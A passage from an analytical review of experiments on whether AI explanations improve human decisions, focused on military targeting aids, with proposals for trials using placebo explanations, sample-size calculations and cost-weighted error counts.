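Final accuracy was 62% without explanations, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the chatbot. The system was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so accepting every verdict would have scored 70%. People with the chatbot did barely better than that, and their final answers agreed with the system 89% of the time. They also had the lowest RSR, meaning they were the least likely to keep a correct first judgement when the system's advice was wrong.

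People did not seem to notice this difference. They rated their trust in the chatbot at 4.23 and in the dashboard at 4.20, and they rated usefulness and their own understanding slightly higher for the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made the advice easier to accept and the uncertainty harder to see.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether the three groups differed overall, so the gap between the dashboard and the chatbot could be due to chance. They report a significant effect on how often people switched to correct advice (RAIR), which averaged 0.35, 0.50 and 0.48. But individual scores varied so much that, by a rough calculation from the published averages, groups of 19 people should not have produced a significant result. The fall in RSR and the rise in accuracy are better supported. Some of the gain in accuracy may still have come from having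 more data, because the dashboard also contained flight data and network logs, while the group without explanations had only the verdict.

Laszlo Pokorny studied 135 military logistics professionals from France, India, Japan and the United States, a group much closer to the intended users. They worked with a prototype that predicted logistics risks correctly 83.3% of the time. The experiment combined three ways of presenting the prototype's output (Shapley values, counterfactuals and confidence intervals) with three situations (permissive, degraded and contested), which gave nine groups of about 15 people.

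The situation had the largest effect on trust calibration, accounting for about 52% of the variance that the other factors left unexplained. The interaction between situation and explanation accounted for about 14%. Shapley values worked best in contested situations and counterfactuals in permissive ones. The type of explanation mattered most for satisfaction.

These results could help a designer choose between explanations, but they can't show whether any explanation was better than none, because every group received one of the three kinds of output. The group with confidence intervals comes closest to a control, since an interval expresses uncertainty without giving a reason. Pokorny also measured decision quality, but the abstract gives no result for it. In a 12-week follow-up with 45 people, trust grew fastest with counterfactuals, which would be an improvement only if people had trusted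 the system too little at the start.

### Meta-analyses

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

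These results did not differ significantly between experiments in which the AI gave explanations and those in which it did not. This is fairly weak evidence about explanations, because the two groups of experiments also differed in many other ways. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) more directly compared people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received advice alone, and also found no significant difference in performance.

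The evidence linking explanations to trust is more consistent. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation. Together, these results suggest that adding an explanation to a decision-support system is likely to make people trust it more but may not improve their decisions.

Even if their average effect is near zero, explanations may greatly improve decisions in some tasks, such as inspecting circuit boards, and worsen them in others. The experiments in the two analyses of performance also predate current language models, whose explanations are more fluent and may be more persuasive.

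### Why the results conflict

Experiments differ in how easily people can use the explanation to check the answer. A factory worker can compare the part that the heat map marks with a picture of a faultless board and see whether something is missing. A radiologist who looks at the marked part of a lung still has to decide whether it contains a lesion, which is the hardest part of the job. This may be why heat maps helped the workers reject wrong advice but did not help the radiologists do so. In the drone experiment, the explanations referred to properties of network traffic, which are even harder to check by eye.

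An operator can easily check "launch tubes on the roof" against a clear image of the parked vehicle, but can't easily check "near a known launch site" unless the screen also shows the source and date of the site's entry. An explanation the operator can't check may still make the flag seem better supported.

Results also depend on whether the AI is more accurate than the person. Suppose an explanation makes operators 20 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, and that they disagree with the detector about 100 vehicles. If the detector is right about 80 of these, operators gain 16 correct labels and lose 4. If it is right about 50, they gain 10 and lose 10. If it is right about 30, they gain 6 and lose 14. The explanation increases acceptance by the same amount each time, but researchers would conclude that it helps in the first case, makes no difference in the second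 and does harm in the third.

An experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception found that explanations improved decisions. But the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so anything that made people accept more advice would have raised their accuracy. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used this gap to explain why their own results differed. In their income-prediction task, the AI was right 75% of the time and people about 63%, and charts of Shapley values neither improved accuracy nor helped people decide when to trust the AI. However, only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

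An operator who correctly doubts the AI's advice still needs a better answer of her own. Zhang and colleagues found that people in their experiments tended to struggle with the same cases as the AI, so information about when the AI was likely to be wrong did not improve their decisions. Military operators may have an advantage if they have information that the model lacks, such as a call from a patrol that has just driven past the vehicle.

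Reading an explanation takes time and attention. The heat maps took almost none, and participants who saw them were no slower. CAMEL's explanations took far longer, and the team's first, more complicated version of the game failed partly for this reason. Users had about an hour with the explanations, which was not enough to cover everything the agent might do. Druce and colleagues considered the agents too complex to explain during play, so they offered the explanations as training after a game. A similar approach might suit the launcher detector, with long explanations in training and a single line on the screen during a mission.

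More detailed explanations do not necessarily help. In Madumal and colleagues' experiment, detailed causal explanations scored slightly below short ones, although the difference was not significant. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of AI assistants for cybersecurity analysts, found that explanation style affected accuracy, trust calibration and workload. It recommends explanations that users can manipulate, such as counterfactuals, for teams of experienced analysts. Making an explanation easier to read can also lead people to check less, as seems to have happened with the drone chatbot, which spared them the work of searching a dashboard.

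Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment by choosing different outcomes. The drone study looks like a success judged by accuracy but a failure judged by resistance to wrong advice. The radiologists improved in balanced accuracy but not in the share of lesions they caught. In targeting, a similar gain would mean that operators mistook fewer trucks for launchers while finding the same share of launchers, which a commander might value highly.

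Trust is a poor measure of decision quality. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between a language model that explained its plans and one that didn't, when the plans were equally correct. The study suggests that people may have cared mainly about whether the plans were correct, or that the explanations may have helped them adjust their trust by revealing the planner's limits. In the second case, the explanations were useful even though average trust didn't change significantly. Measuring how often people relied on correct and incorrect plans would distinguish the two possibilities.

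### Did the explanations give the causes?

Few of the experiments checked whether their explanations met the causal-reasons standard. The table judges them by how each technique works.

| Experiment | Explanation | Result | Would it meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Action influence graph | Better predictions of the agent's actions | No, it gives the effects of an action, not what caused the agent to choose it |
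| Druce and colleagues | CAMEL | Better mental models and joint performance | Yes, where its causal model matches the agent |
| University of Melbourne | Account of the planner's decision process | Better resource allocation and more trust | Only if it describes the process that produced the plan |
| Senoner and colleagues | Heat maps | Higher accuracy | Unknown without changing the marked areas and rerunning the model |
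| Zhang and colleagues | Shapley values | No detectable effect | Not reliably |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Shapley values, counterfactuals and "what if" tests | Higher accuracy, less resistance to wrong advice | The counterfactuals and "what if" tests could, but Shapley values don't reliably |
| Pokorny | Shapley values, counterfactuals or confidence intervals | Best format for trust calibration varied with the situation | Only the counterfactuals could |

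CAMEL has the strongest case for meeting the standard. Unusually, its team had planted the agent's faults, so they knew the true cause of each planted failure and could check the explanations against it. Senoner and colleagues tried other heat-map methods on the X-rays and got similar maps, but methods that agree with one another can all be wrong about the model. Nguyen and colleagues describe a better test of their Shapley values. It replaces the highest-scoring inputs with other realistic values and measures how far the system's confidence in its verdict falls. This can show that the top inputs matter as a group, but not that each one does.

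Meeting the standard does not predict whether an explanation helped. Heat maps that nobody had shown to be faithful greatly improved factory inspection. The drone dashboard included tools that could show what would have changed a verdict, but people given the dashboard gave up more correct judgements than people without explanations. Those with the dashboard may have ignored these tools in favour of the Shapley values, or found the tools too hard to apply.

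To test whether true causes matter to decisions, researchers would have to give everyone the same advice, but give some people true explanations and others equally convincing false ones. One experiment that Senoner and colleagues discuss came close to this. Participants saw explanations from both a normal model and a deliberately biased one, and explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the biased explanations may have reduced trust in the AI as a whole. If so, a few bad explanations could lead operators to discount good ones too.

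## How do military personnel respond to AI advice, with and without explanations?

In recent experiments on the use of force, military personnel tended to be wary of AI advice or to ignore it, and few followed it blindly. Only one of the four main experiments tested anything like an explanation. In that experiment, extra information made people as willing to act on a machine's advice as on a human officer's, but the results didn't establish that their decisions were better.

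### A replica of a targeting system

The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as a survey with simulated decisions, in which the intelligence about a target comes from either AI or human analysts. The team wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seems objective, or trust it less because of its limits and the uncertainty over who is responsible for its errors.

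Military personnel in one study trusted AI advice less than human advice. According to Shereshevsky, they approved strikes more readily when a human officer, rather than an AI, had supplied the intelligence, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. The study's abstract, reproduced on Schneier on Security, calls the added detail "explainable AI" features and reports that it also led to more thoughtful evaluations of the advice.

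The most specific description of these features is a reader's comment under the abstract that mentions strike scenarios with "three points of source data". If the comment is accurate, participants saw some of the intelligence behind a recommendation. For the parked vehicle, this might be a drone image, an intercepted radio call and last week's report of a launch nearby.

The operator can check the items on such a list, but she can't tell from it which ones led the system to recommend the vehicle. The system might have made the same recommendation without the image and the call, in which case the old report was the only cause. Source data therefore helps answer "Why should I believe that this is a launcher?" but not "Why did the system flag it?" It shows where the information came from, which would meet only part of the causal-reasons standard's practical requirements.

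Another commenter, who says he used to work with analysts, objects that people who are shown a system's inputs still can't tell whether it left others out. This is a particular problem with a short list, where three items that support a strike could look convincing even if the system also had a fourth that identified the vehicle as a crane truck.

It is also unclear how the gap closed. Suppose participants approved 70% of strikes that human officers recommended and 55% of those that the AI recommended. Added detail could raise approval of the AI's recommendations to 70%, or it could make people more cautious about human advice and lower approval of the officers' recommendations to 55%. The abstract's statement that algorithm aversion fell suggests that approvals of AI advice rose, but a smaller gap alone doesn't show this. The commenter also describes the detail as a feature of the second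 experiment. If everyone in that experiment received it, some of the change could be due to differences between the participants in the two experiments.

More approvals are an improvement only if the advice was right. The reported results compare responses to human and AI advice, but they don't compare responses to right and wrong advice. "Algorithm aversion" here means people trusted the AI less than a human source, and the absence of automation bias seems to mean they didn't trust it more. Neither finding shows how often they approved a strike on the wrong target.

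Reluctance to follow the AI could be a sign of good calibration if the AI really is less reliable than human officers. For example, an officer might approve a strike if she is at least 80% sure of the target, but require 90% if civilians are likely to die. If she is 95% sure of targets from intelligence officers and 85% sure of targets from the AI, she will approve both when no civilians are nearby, but only the human officers' targets when civilians are at risk. Her opinion of the AI is the same in both cases, yet she treats its advice differently only when collateral damage is high, which is where the experiment found the largest gap.

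Seeing the source data might raise her confidence in the AI's targets to 92% and close the gap. The increase would be good if the data were strong evidence but dangerous if they only looked thorough.

Approvals also depend on more than trust in the advice or a judgement that the target is correct. According to the same commenter, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. These differences wouldn't bias the comparison between AI and human officers if the researchers assigned the source of the advice at random.

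### Right and wrong advice at West Point

Researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice only if the task has known answers, so Kahn and colleagues used pictures of aircraft. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and then classified ten more under time pressure. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their mind.

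The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and how well tested the source was said to be. Some sources were described as having "extensive testing and training", and others as still undergoing testing. No recommendation came with a reason, so the experiment can't show how cadets respond to explanations.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Their main comparison included only the AI's recommendations and the easier aircraft, whose features participants could check for themselves.

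| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials compared | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected right advice, share of all trials compared | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. On trials with wrong advice alone, the rates are about twice as high, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, accuracy in practice, background in AI and beliefs about AI. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

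The rates for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switch their answer to match it, and they acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The count of rejections also seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch.

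The 516 cadet trials appear to be all of the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about half of them. If so, cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice in 229 of about 258 cases, or 89%. But they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of these cases they probably agreed with the advice from the start.

The public got only 52% right in practice, so the advice had more mistakes to correct. If accuracy in practice carried over to the timed trials, cadets accepted correct advice about half the time when their first answer was wrong, and the public about a fifth of the time. These estimates are crude, and a slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change them a lot. Still, the cadets may have had a real advantage despite the similar rates of 44.4% and 45.1%.

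The same way of counting would also credit someone with correctly rejecting wrong advice if they were wrong at first and the advice matched their answer. RSR leaves out such cases, so the adjusted rates can't be converted into it.

Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. Their rates for AI and human sources (6.5% and 6.1%) did not differ significantly. The public hardly responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of good calibration, and it would be sensible in real life, where a well-tested system is more likely to be right. But in the experiment, the well-tested source was wrong as often as the other. The cadets responded to a claim about reliability they could not check, and a false claim might have influenced them just as much.

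It isn't clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI helped, but say they can't prove it. Their statistical model gives little support to the idea that AI education helped, since neither background in AI nor beliefs about AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in ways the model doesn't cover. The cadets came from one demanding institution in one country and took the survey three years after the other group, when AI tools had become more familiar.

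Cadets and the public reported similar trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. A trust questionnaire alone would barely have distinguished the groups. The cadets were more positive about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

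### Labels that made no detectable difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had trainee officers decide whether to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 cadets from the Australian Defence Force Academy each played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person appeared. They could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders required "positive identification of hostile intent" before firing.

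One series of clips showed a person in military or civilian clothing carrying a rifle or a camera. The other showed a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating those of Athena AI, a real object-recognition product, and the rest had neither. The labels were correct in some clips and incorrect in others. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it complied with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

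The labels had no statistically significant effect on correct decisions in either series, whether the video was clear or blurry, but the object the person carried often did. In the clear clips of the first series, the coefficient was −1.72 (standard error 0.18) for a camera instead of a rifle and 0.00 (standard error 0.21) for correct labels.

If these coefficients come from a standard logit model, as their format suggests, cadets made the correct decision in about 93% of the clear clips with a rifle but only 29% of those with a camera, which means they shot most of the people carrying cameras. In the blurry clips, the figures are about 82% and 14%. Dobos and colleagues don't discuss these implications.

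Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets ignored the labels because they preferred to trust their own eyes. That may be true, but the cadets often misjudged what they saw, and a correct label should have been very useful in the camera clips. The instructions had warned that labels could be wrong, which may explain some of the mistrust. The cadets may also have been more afraid of believing a false "camera" label, which may get a gunner's colleague killed, than of ignoring a true one, which endangers a stranger.

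The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Its 972 decisions were split across two series and two levels of video quality. When the labels were correct, the standard error for the clear camera clips allows a rate of correct decisions from about 22% to 38%. In the second series, cadets were right about 95% of the time in clear video, so the labels could improve their accuracy only slightly.

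The strongest hint of an effect came from the blurry clips in the first series, where cadets did somewhat worse without labels than with them, but the difference was not significant. Incorrect labels seemed to help at least as much as correct ones. If the difference is real, the boxes may have helped by drawing attention to the object, whether or not the label was correct.

The result is evidence about labels such as "rifle", which identify an object without recommending that anyone shoot or explaining the classification. A gunner might ignore the label "camera" but look again if the screen also marked the lens and strap.

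### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw many of their generals and admirals. The survey used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people rate descriptions with randomly combined features so that a researcher can estimate the effect of each feature. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. They rated their trust in nine versions of it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

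The descriptions varied in nine ways:

- the platform and its purpose;
- its precision and its degree of autonomy;
- the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved;
- its contribution to the mission;
- who regulated it, and which other country used it.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, with the highest level lowering it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control, and fully autonomous strikes were especially unpopular. Neither the platform nor use by another country, including China or Russia, made a significant difference.

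None of the features was an explanation, so the survey doesn't show whether these officers would trust a system more if it gave its reasons. The officers also received no advice and made no decisions. They only gave ratings, although Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology that one expects to perform reliably. The descriptions included how many civilians the technology would kill, which an operator can't know in advance, so a low rating may reflect disapproval of the outcome as much as doubt about the AI.

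Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as those made in a crisis. But the survey's wording fits weapons and equipment better, and the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes the experiment as a study of partnership with AI on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers' attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

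### Why the findings differ

| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome measured | Can it count wrong advice followed? | Explanation tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | AI or human officers as the source, with more or less detail | Willingness to approve a strike | Not from the reported comparison | Apparently source data |
| Kahn and colleagues | AI or human source, well tested or still in testing | Change of answer after advice | Yes | No |
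| Dobos and colleagues | Correct, incorrect or no labels | Correct decision to shoot or hold fire | Only as an average effect of incorrect labels | No |
| Lushenko | Descriptions of a technology | Stated trust | No | No |

The Israeli and West Point studies both compared an AI source with a human one, but only the Israeli study found a preference for the human source. Civilian harm may explain the difference. The West Point cadets classified aircraft and had no civilian casualties to weigh, while the Israeli participants approved strikes, and that preference was strongest when collateral damage was high. The officers in Lushenko's study also lost the most trust when civilians died. Military personnel may treat human and AI sources alike when they are only identifying something, but demand more from a machine when civilian lives depend on its advice. An experiment that gave the same people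 both kinds of decision could test this.

It probably also matters whether people can check the advice. The West Point cadets could compare the easier aircraft with a guide, and the Australians could watch the person in the video. An officer who receives a name or an address from an intelligence database has no such way to check it, so even a short list of sources could make a big difference. This may be why added detail had such a clear effect in Israel.

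People may defer to a machine much more readily when they are unsure of what they saw. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people the difficult visual task of telling enemy combatants from civilians with a robot's advice. They concluded that participants trusted the advice too much. In one of their two experiments, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

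The experiments therefore don't refute the common fear that operators will approve whatever a machine suggests. Shereshevsky calls his team's work a single study with clear limitations and wants researchers to look for the conditions that make people rely on AI more or less.

### What surveys and simulations leave out

Participants in these experiments knew that their decisions wouldn't kill anyone, which may have made them less careful than they would be in war. They may also have been more careful because researchers were watching. One commenter on the Israeli study raised this second possibility after comparing its results with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. The experiments also didn't reproduce the exhaustion of a long campaign. Lushenko notes that his survey omits the anxiety and lack of sleep that affect decisions in a crisis.

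The participants had little time to get used to the systems. West Point cadets each received at most ten recommendations, about half of them wrong, in a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Such brief exposure can't show whether an operator would check less carefully after hundreds of correct flags, or become more suspicious after a single bad error.

Cadets are not yet operators, and the Australian and West Point participants decided alone. In a targeting cell, the operator has colleagues to consult and superiors who want results. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military could instruct its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the organisation's procedures, even if no individual operator was prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues propose studying this in laboratory experiments with whole teams.

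The experiments also provide little evidence about the number of strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. Suppose officers approved 90% of the human-led targets but only half of the AI's. They would still approve 25 AI targets a day, and by the fourth day they would have approved more than the 90 they approved from the human-led process in a year. An experiment that measured only approval rates would record this as algorithm aversion.

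## How could a trial show an effect on mission performance?

None of the four main experiments with military personnel isolated the effect of explanations on mission performance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells US testers to state which definition of explainable AI they use and to measure how explanations affect mission performance and operators' decisions. It provides no ready-made measure, so each test team has to design its own trial.

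### Finding the decisions an explanation could change

For the launcher detector, testers would start by interviewing operators and analysing their work to find out what they must notice, judge and decide. Suppose crews can accept a flag, reject it or ask for another drone pass, and they always ask for another pass near a village. An explanation can't change that decision, so including many vehicles near villages in the trial would hide any effect the explanation has elsewhere.

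Interviews also supply cases for the trial. An operator might remember an alert that the aid based on a launch site abandoned years earlier. An explanation that named the site could have exposed the error, so the trial should contain a similar case. Roth and colleagues recommend building scenarios from such incidents. They base a test's questions on what the aid should improve, what has gone wrong for people using similar aids, and where the system is likely to fail.

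Before the trial, testers should write down which decision each explanation ought to change, and in which direction. Otherwise they could search through dozens of outcomes until one looks like a success.

### Four conditions

Testers would then assign crews at random to work without AI, with the detector alone, with the detector and a faithful explanation, or with the detector and an explanation of the same length that carries no information. All crews would see the same vehicles.

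| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| No AI and detector alone | The value of the advice, mixed with the effect of expecting help |
| Detector alone and uninformative explanation | The effect of having any explanation on the screen |
| Uninformative and faithful explanation | The effect of what the explanation tells the crew |
| No AI and faithful explanation | Whether the whole package beats working without it |

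The crews without AI also show how hard the cases are. If they mistake 8% of the crane trucks for launchers, and crews with the detector alone accept 20% of its wrong flags on the same trucks, the advice probably accounts for only about 12 of those 20 percentage points. Testers can make this estimate without asking crews to judge each case before seeing the advice, which would change the task.

People may also perform differently simply because they believe AI is helping them. Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024), in *Evaluating Interactive AI*, describe this as a placebo effect. The effect could distort the comparison with crews who have no AI, but it should influence the three groups with the detector about equally.

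Those three groups need access to the same data. At a workshop for the US Army, reported in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the engineer Karen Feigh described an experiment that gave people a better view of the information behind an automated system's suggestions. They performed better, trusted the system less and were better at noticing its mistakes, although the suggestions had not changed. If only the faithful explanation showed the age of a launch-site entry, crews who saw it might do better because they knew the date, not because they knew what caused the flag. Every crew's map should therefore show the date. If that alone prevents the errors, the military can improve the map instead of paying for explanations.

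### The uninformative explanation

The idea of an empty explanation comes from a 1970s experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which researchers asked to jump the queue for a library photocopier. When the researchers wanted to copy only a few pages, 60% of people agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if told the researcher was in a rush. With the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed.

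*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared real explanations, empty explanations and no explanations in a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people without explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten who saw real explanations and four of the ten who saw empty ones. The groups were tiny, but if the study had compared only real explanations with none, the whole difference would have seemed to come from the content of the explanations.

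In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the content of the explanations did affect performance. In the study, 189 people practised choosing the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their state pension, then took a test without help. During practice, one group read informative explanations such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". Another read empty ones, such as a statement that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits". In the test, the informative group was wrong by 2.52 years on average, the empty group by 3.05 and a group without explanations by 2.87. People were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study of chess puzzles by the same researchers, also found higher scores with informative explanations than with empty ones, and no significant difference in satisfaction.

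In the pension study, the group given informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group given empty ones, but not significantly smaller errors than the group given none. A trial therefore needs both controls. If empty text distracts crews, they could perform better with a faithful explanation than with empty text, yet no better than with no explanation.

For the vehicle with the cold engine, the faithful explanation might read: "Flagged because it is near a known launch site. Its shape made no difference here." The uninformative one could read: "Flagged because the system compared it with its launcher profile and found a match." The two are similar in length and tone, but the second would be true of every flag. Testers would first have to confirm the faithful explanation's accuracy by changing the inputs and rerunning the detector.

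In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a different control, an explanation written for another case. They found that explanations of energy forecasts raised judges' confidence but not their accuracy, and that the mere presence of text produced the rise. The judges were language models, so the result only hints at what crews might do. A swapped explanation is also a poor control for a targeting trial because it may be false. A crew told that a cold engine is hot could make more mistakes than it would with no explanation, which would make the faithful explanation look better than it is.

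Crews who see an empty explanation hundreds of times may stop reading it. Varying the wording would help, as would recording how long they look at it. Neither the crews nor the people who score their decisions should know which explanation is the control.

### Planted errors, time pressure and trained crews

The errors that testers plant should resemble the detector's real errors, such as flagging a crane truck beside an abandoned launch site. The faithful explanation can help with this kind of error because it shows that the detector based the flag on location.

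The trial should also include errors that the explanation can't expose, such as a convincing decoy that the detector flags for its launcher shape and hot engine. If crews with faithful explanations reject more of these wrong flags as well as more of those the explanation can expose, they may simply have become more suspicious. Correct flags provide another check, since more suspicious crews would also reject more of those.

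The trial should vary time pressure within each condition. A crew might have thirty seconds for some vehicles and five minutes for others, in random order. An explanation that helps only at five minutes could still be useful for planned targets, but not for a vehicle about to drive away. Averaging results across the two time limits would hide this difference.

The participants should be the people who will use the system. The Department of Defense guidebook tells testers to assess training on representative personnel rather than on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. An engineer who helped build the detector already knows its weakness for launch sites, so has little to learn from the explanation.

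Crews should also return for several sessions. In the first, they may read every explanation because the explanations are new to them. By the fifth, they may have stopped reading them or learned enough about the detector not to need them. Testers could measure how much crews had learned by running a last session without explanations, as in the pension study. If crews who had faithful explanations still reject more wrong flags than other crews, the explanations may belong in training rather than on the live screen.

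### How many cases would it take?

Suppose crews follow wrong advice 20% of the time with the uninformative explanation, and testers want to be able to detect a fall to 10% with the faithful one. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% *power*. The number of wrong-advice cases needed in each condition is roughly:

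n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.10:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

Each condition therefore needs about 200 cases in which the advice is wrong. If the detector is wrong about 5% of vehicles, crews must work through about 4,000 vehicles per condition to encounter that many errors. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 20% to 15%, would take about 900 cases of wrong advice, or 18,000 vehicles.

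These figures assume that every decision is independent. In fact, a trusting crew will tend to follow wrong advice repeatedly, so twenty decisions by one crew provide less information than one decision by each of twenty crews. To allow for this, testers multiply the number of cases by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of wrong-advice cases per crew and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same crew. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 200 wrong-advice cases become 580, and the 4,000 vehicles become 11,600. That is 29 crews per condition, each assessing 400 vehicles. At two minutes per vehicle, each crew would work for more than 13 hours.

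With this correlation, each condition needs more than 20 crews, however many vehicles each crew assesses. Testers could use fewer crews by having each one work in every condition, but a crew that has learned from a faithful explanation that the detector relies on location will still know this when it works without explanations.

If more errors were planted, so that the detector was wrong in 20% of cases, 2,900 vehicles per condition would be enough, or 100 per crew. But frequent errors may make crews more careful than they would be in normal use. A reasonable compromise would be to run the main comparison with frequent errors and have some extra crews work at the realistic rate, to see whether they check less.

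Browne and Bailey (2025) note in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI system may need thousands of simulated test cases before anyone can be confident in it. A computer can run those overnight when it tests the detector alone. Human trials can only go as fast as the crews work, which makes them expensive and probably helps explain why they are rare.

The analysis also has to allow for vehicles that are difficult for everyone. Lukassen and colleagues used a statistical model with a separate adjustment for each case, and a crew trial would also need an adjustment for each crew.

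If a trial finds no effect, the explanations may be useless or the trial may have had too few cases. To tell which, testers should decide beforehand what effect would be too small to matter, such as 3 percentage points, and check whether the results rule out anything larger. *Beyond Satisfaction* used this kind of test, with a margin of half a year, to conclude that people given empty explanations did no better or worse than people given none.

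### Weighting errors by their cost

Two groups of crews can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in their value to a mission. Suppose that crews in each condition assess 200 launchers and 800 crane trucks:

| | Uninformative explanation | Faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers missed | 20 | 50 |
| Trucks accepted as launchers | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Cost if accepting a truck is five times as bad as missing a launcher | 20 + (5 × 60) = 320 | 50 + (5 × 30) = 200 |
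| Cost if missing a launcher is five times as bad as accepting a truck | (5 × 20) + 60 = 160 | (5 × 50) + 30 = 280 |

Both groups make 80 errors, so the faithful explanation is better only if wrongly accepting a truck is a worse error than missing a launcher. Commanders and their legal advisers should agree on how much weight to give each kind of error before they see any results, or they may be tempted to choose weights that favour the product they want. The weights are only for comparing versions of the software and can't make an unlawful strike lawful.

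The result also depends on how common launchers are. In the trial, one vehicle in five is a launcher, but in the field it might be one in a hundred, so 1,000 vehicles would include 10 launchers and 990 trucks. If error rates stayed the same, crews with the uninformative explanation would miss 1 launcher and accept about 74 trucks, while crews with the faithful one would miss 2 or 3 launchers and accept about 37 trucks. Even if missing a launcher is counted as five times as bad as accepting a truck, the faithful explanation now has the lower weighted error total, at about 50 compared with 79. Testers should therefore recalculate these totals for the mix of vehicles they expect in the field. They should also check that the error rates carry over, since people may overlook more launchers when launchers are rare.

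Delay can also reduce mission performance. A faithful explanation might lead crews to ask for more drone passes, which would prevent some errors but give some launchers time to leave.

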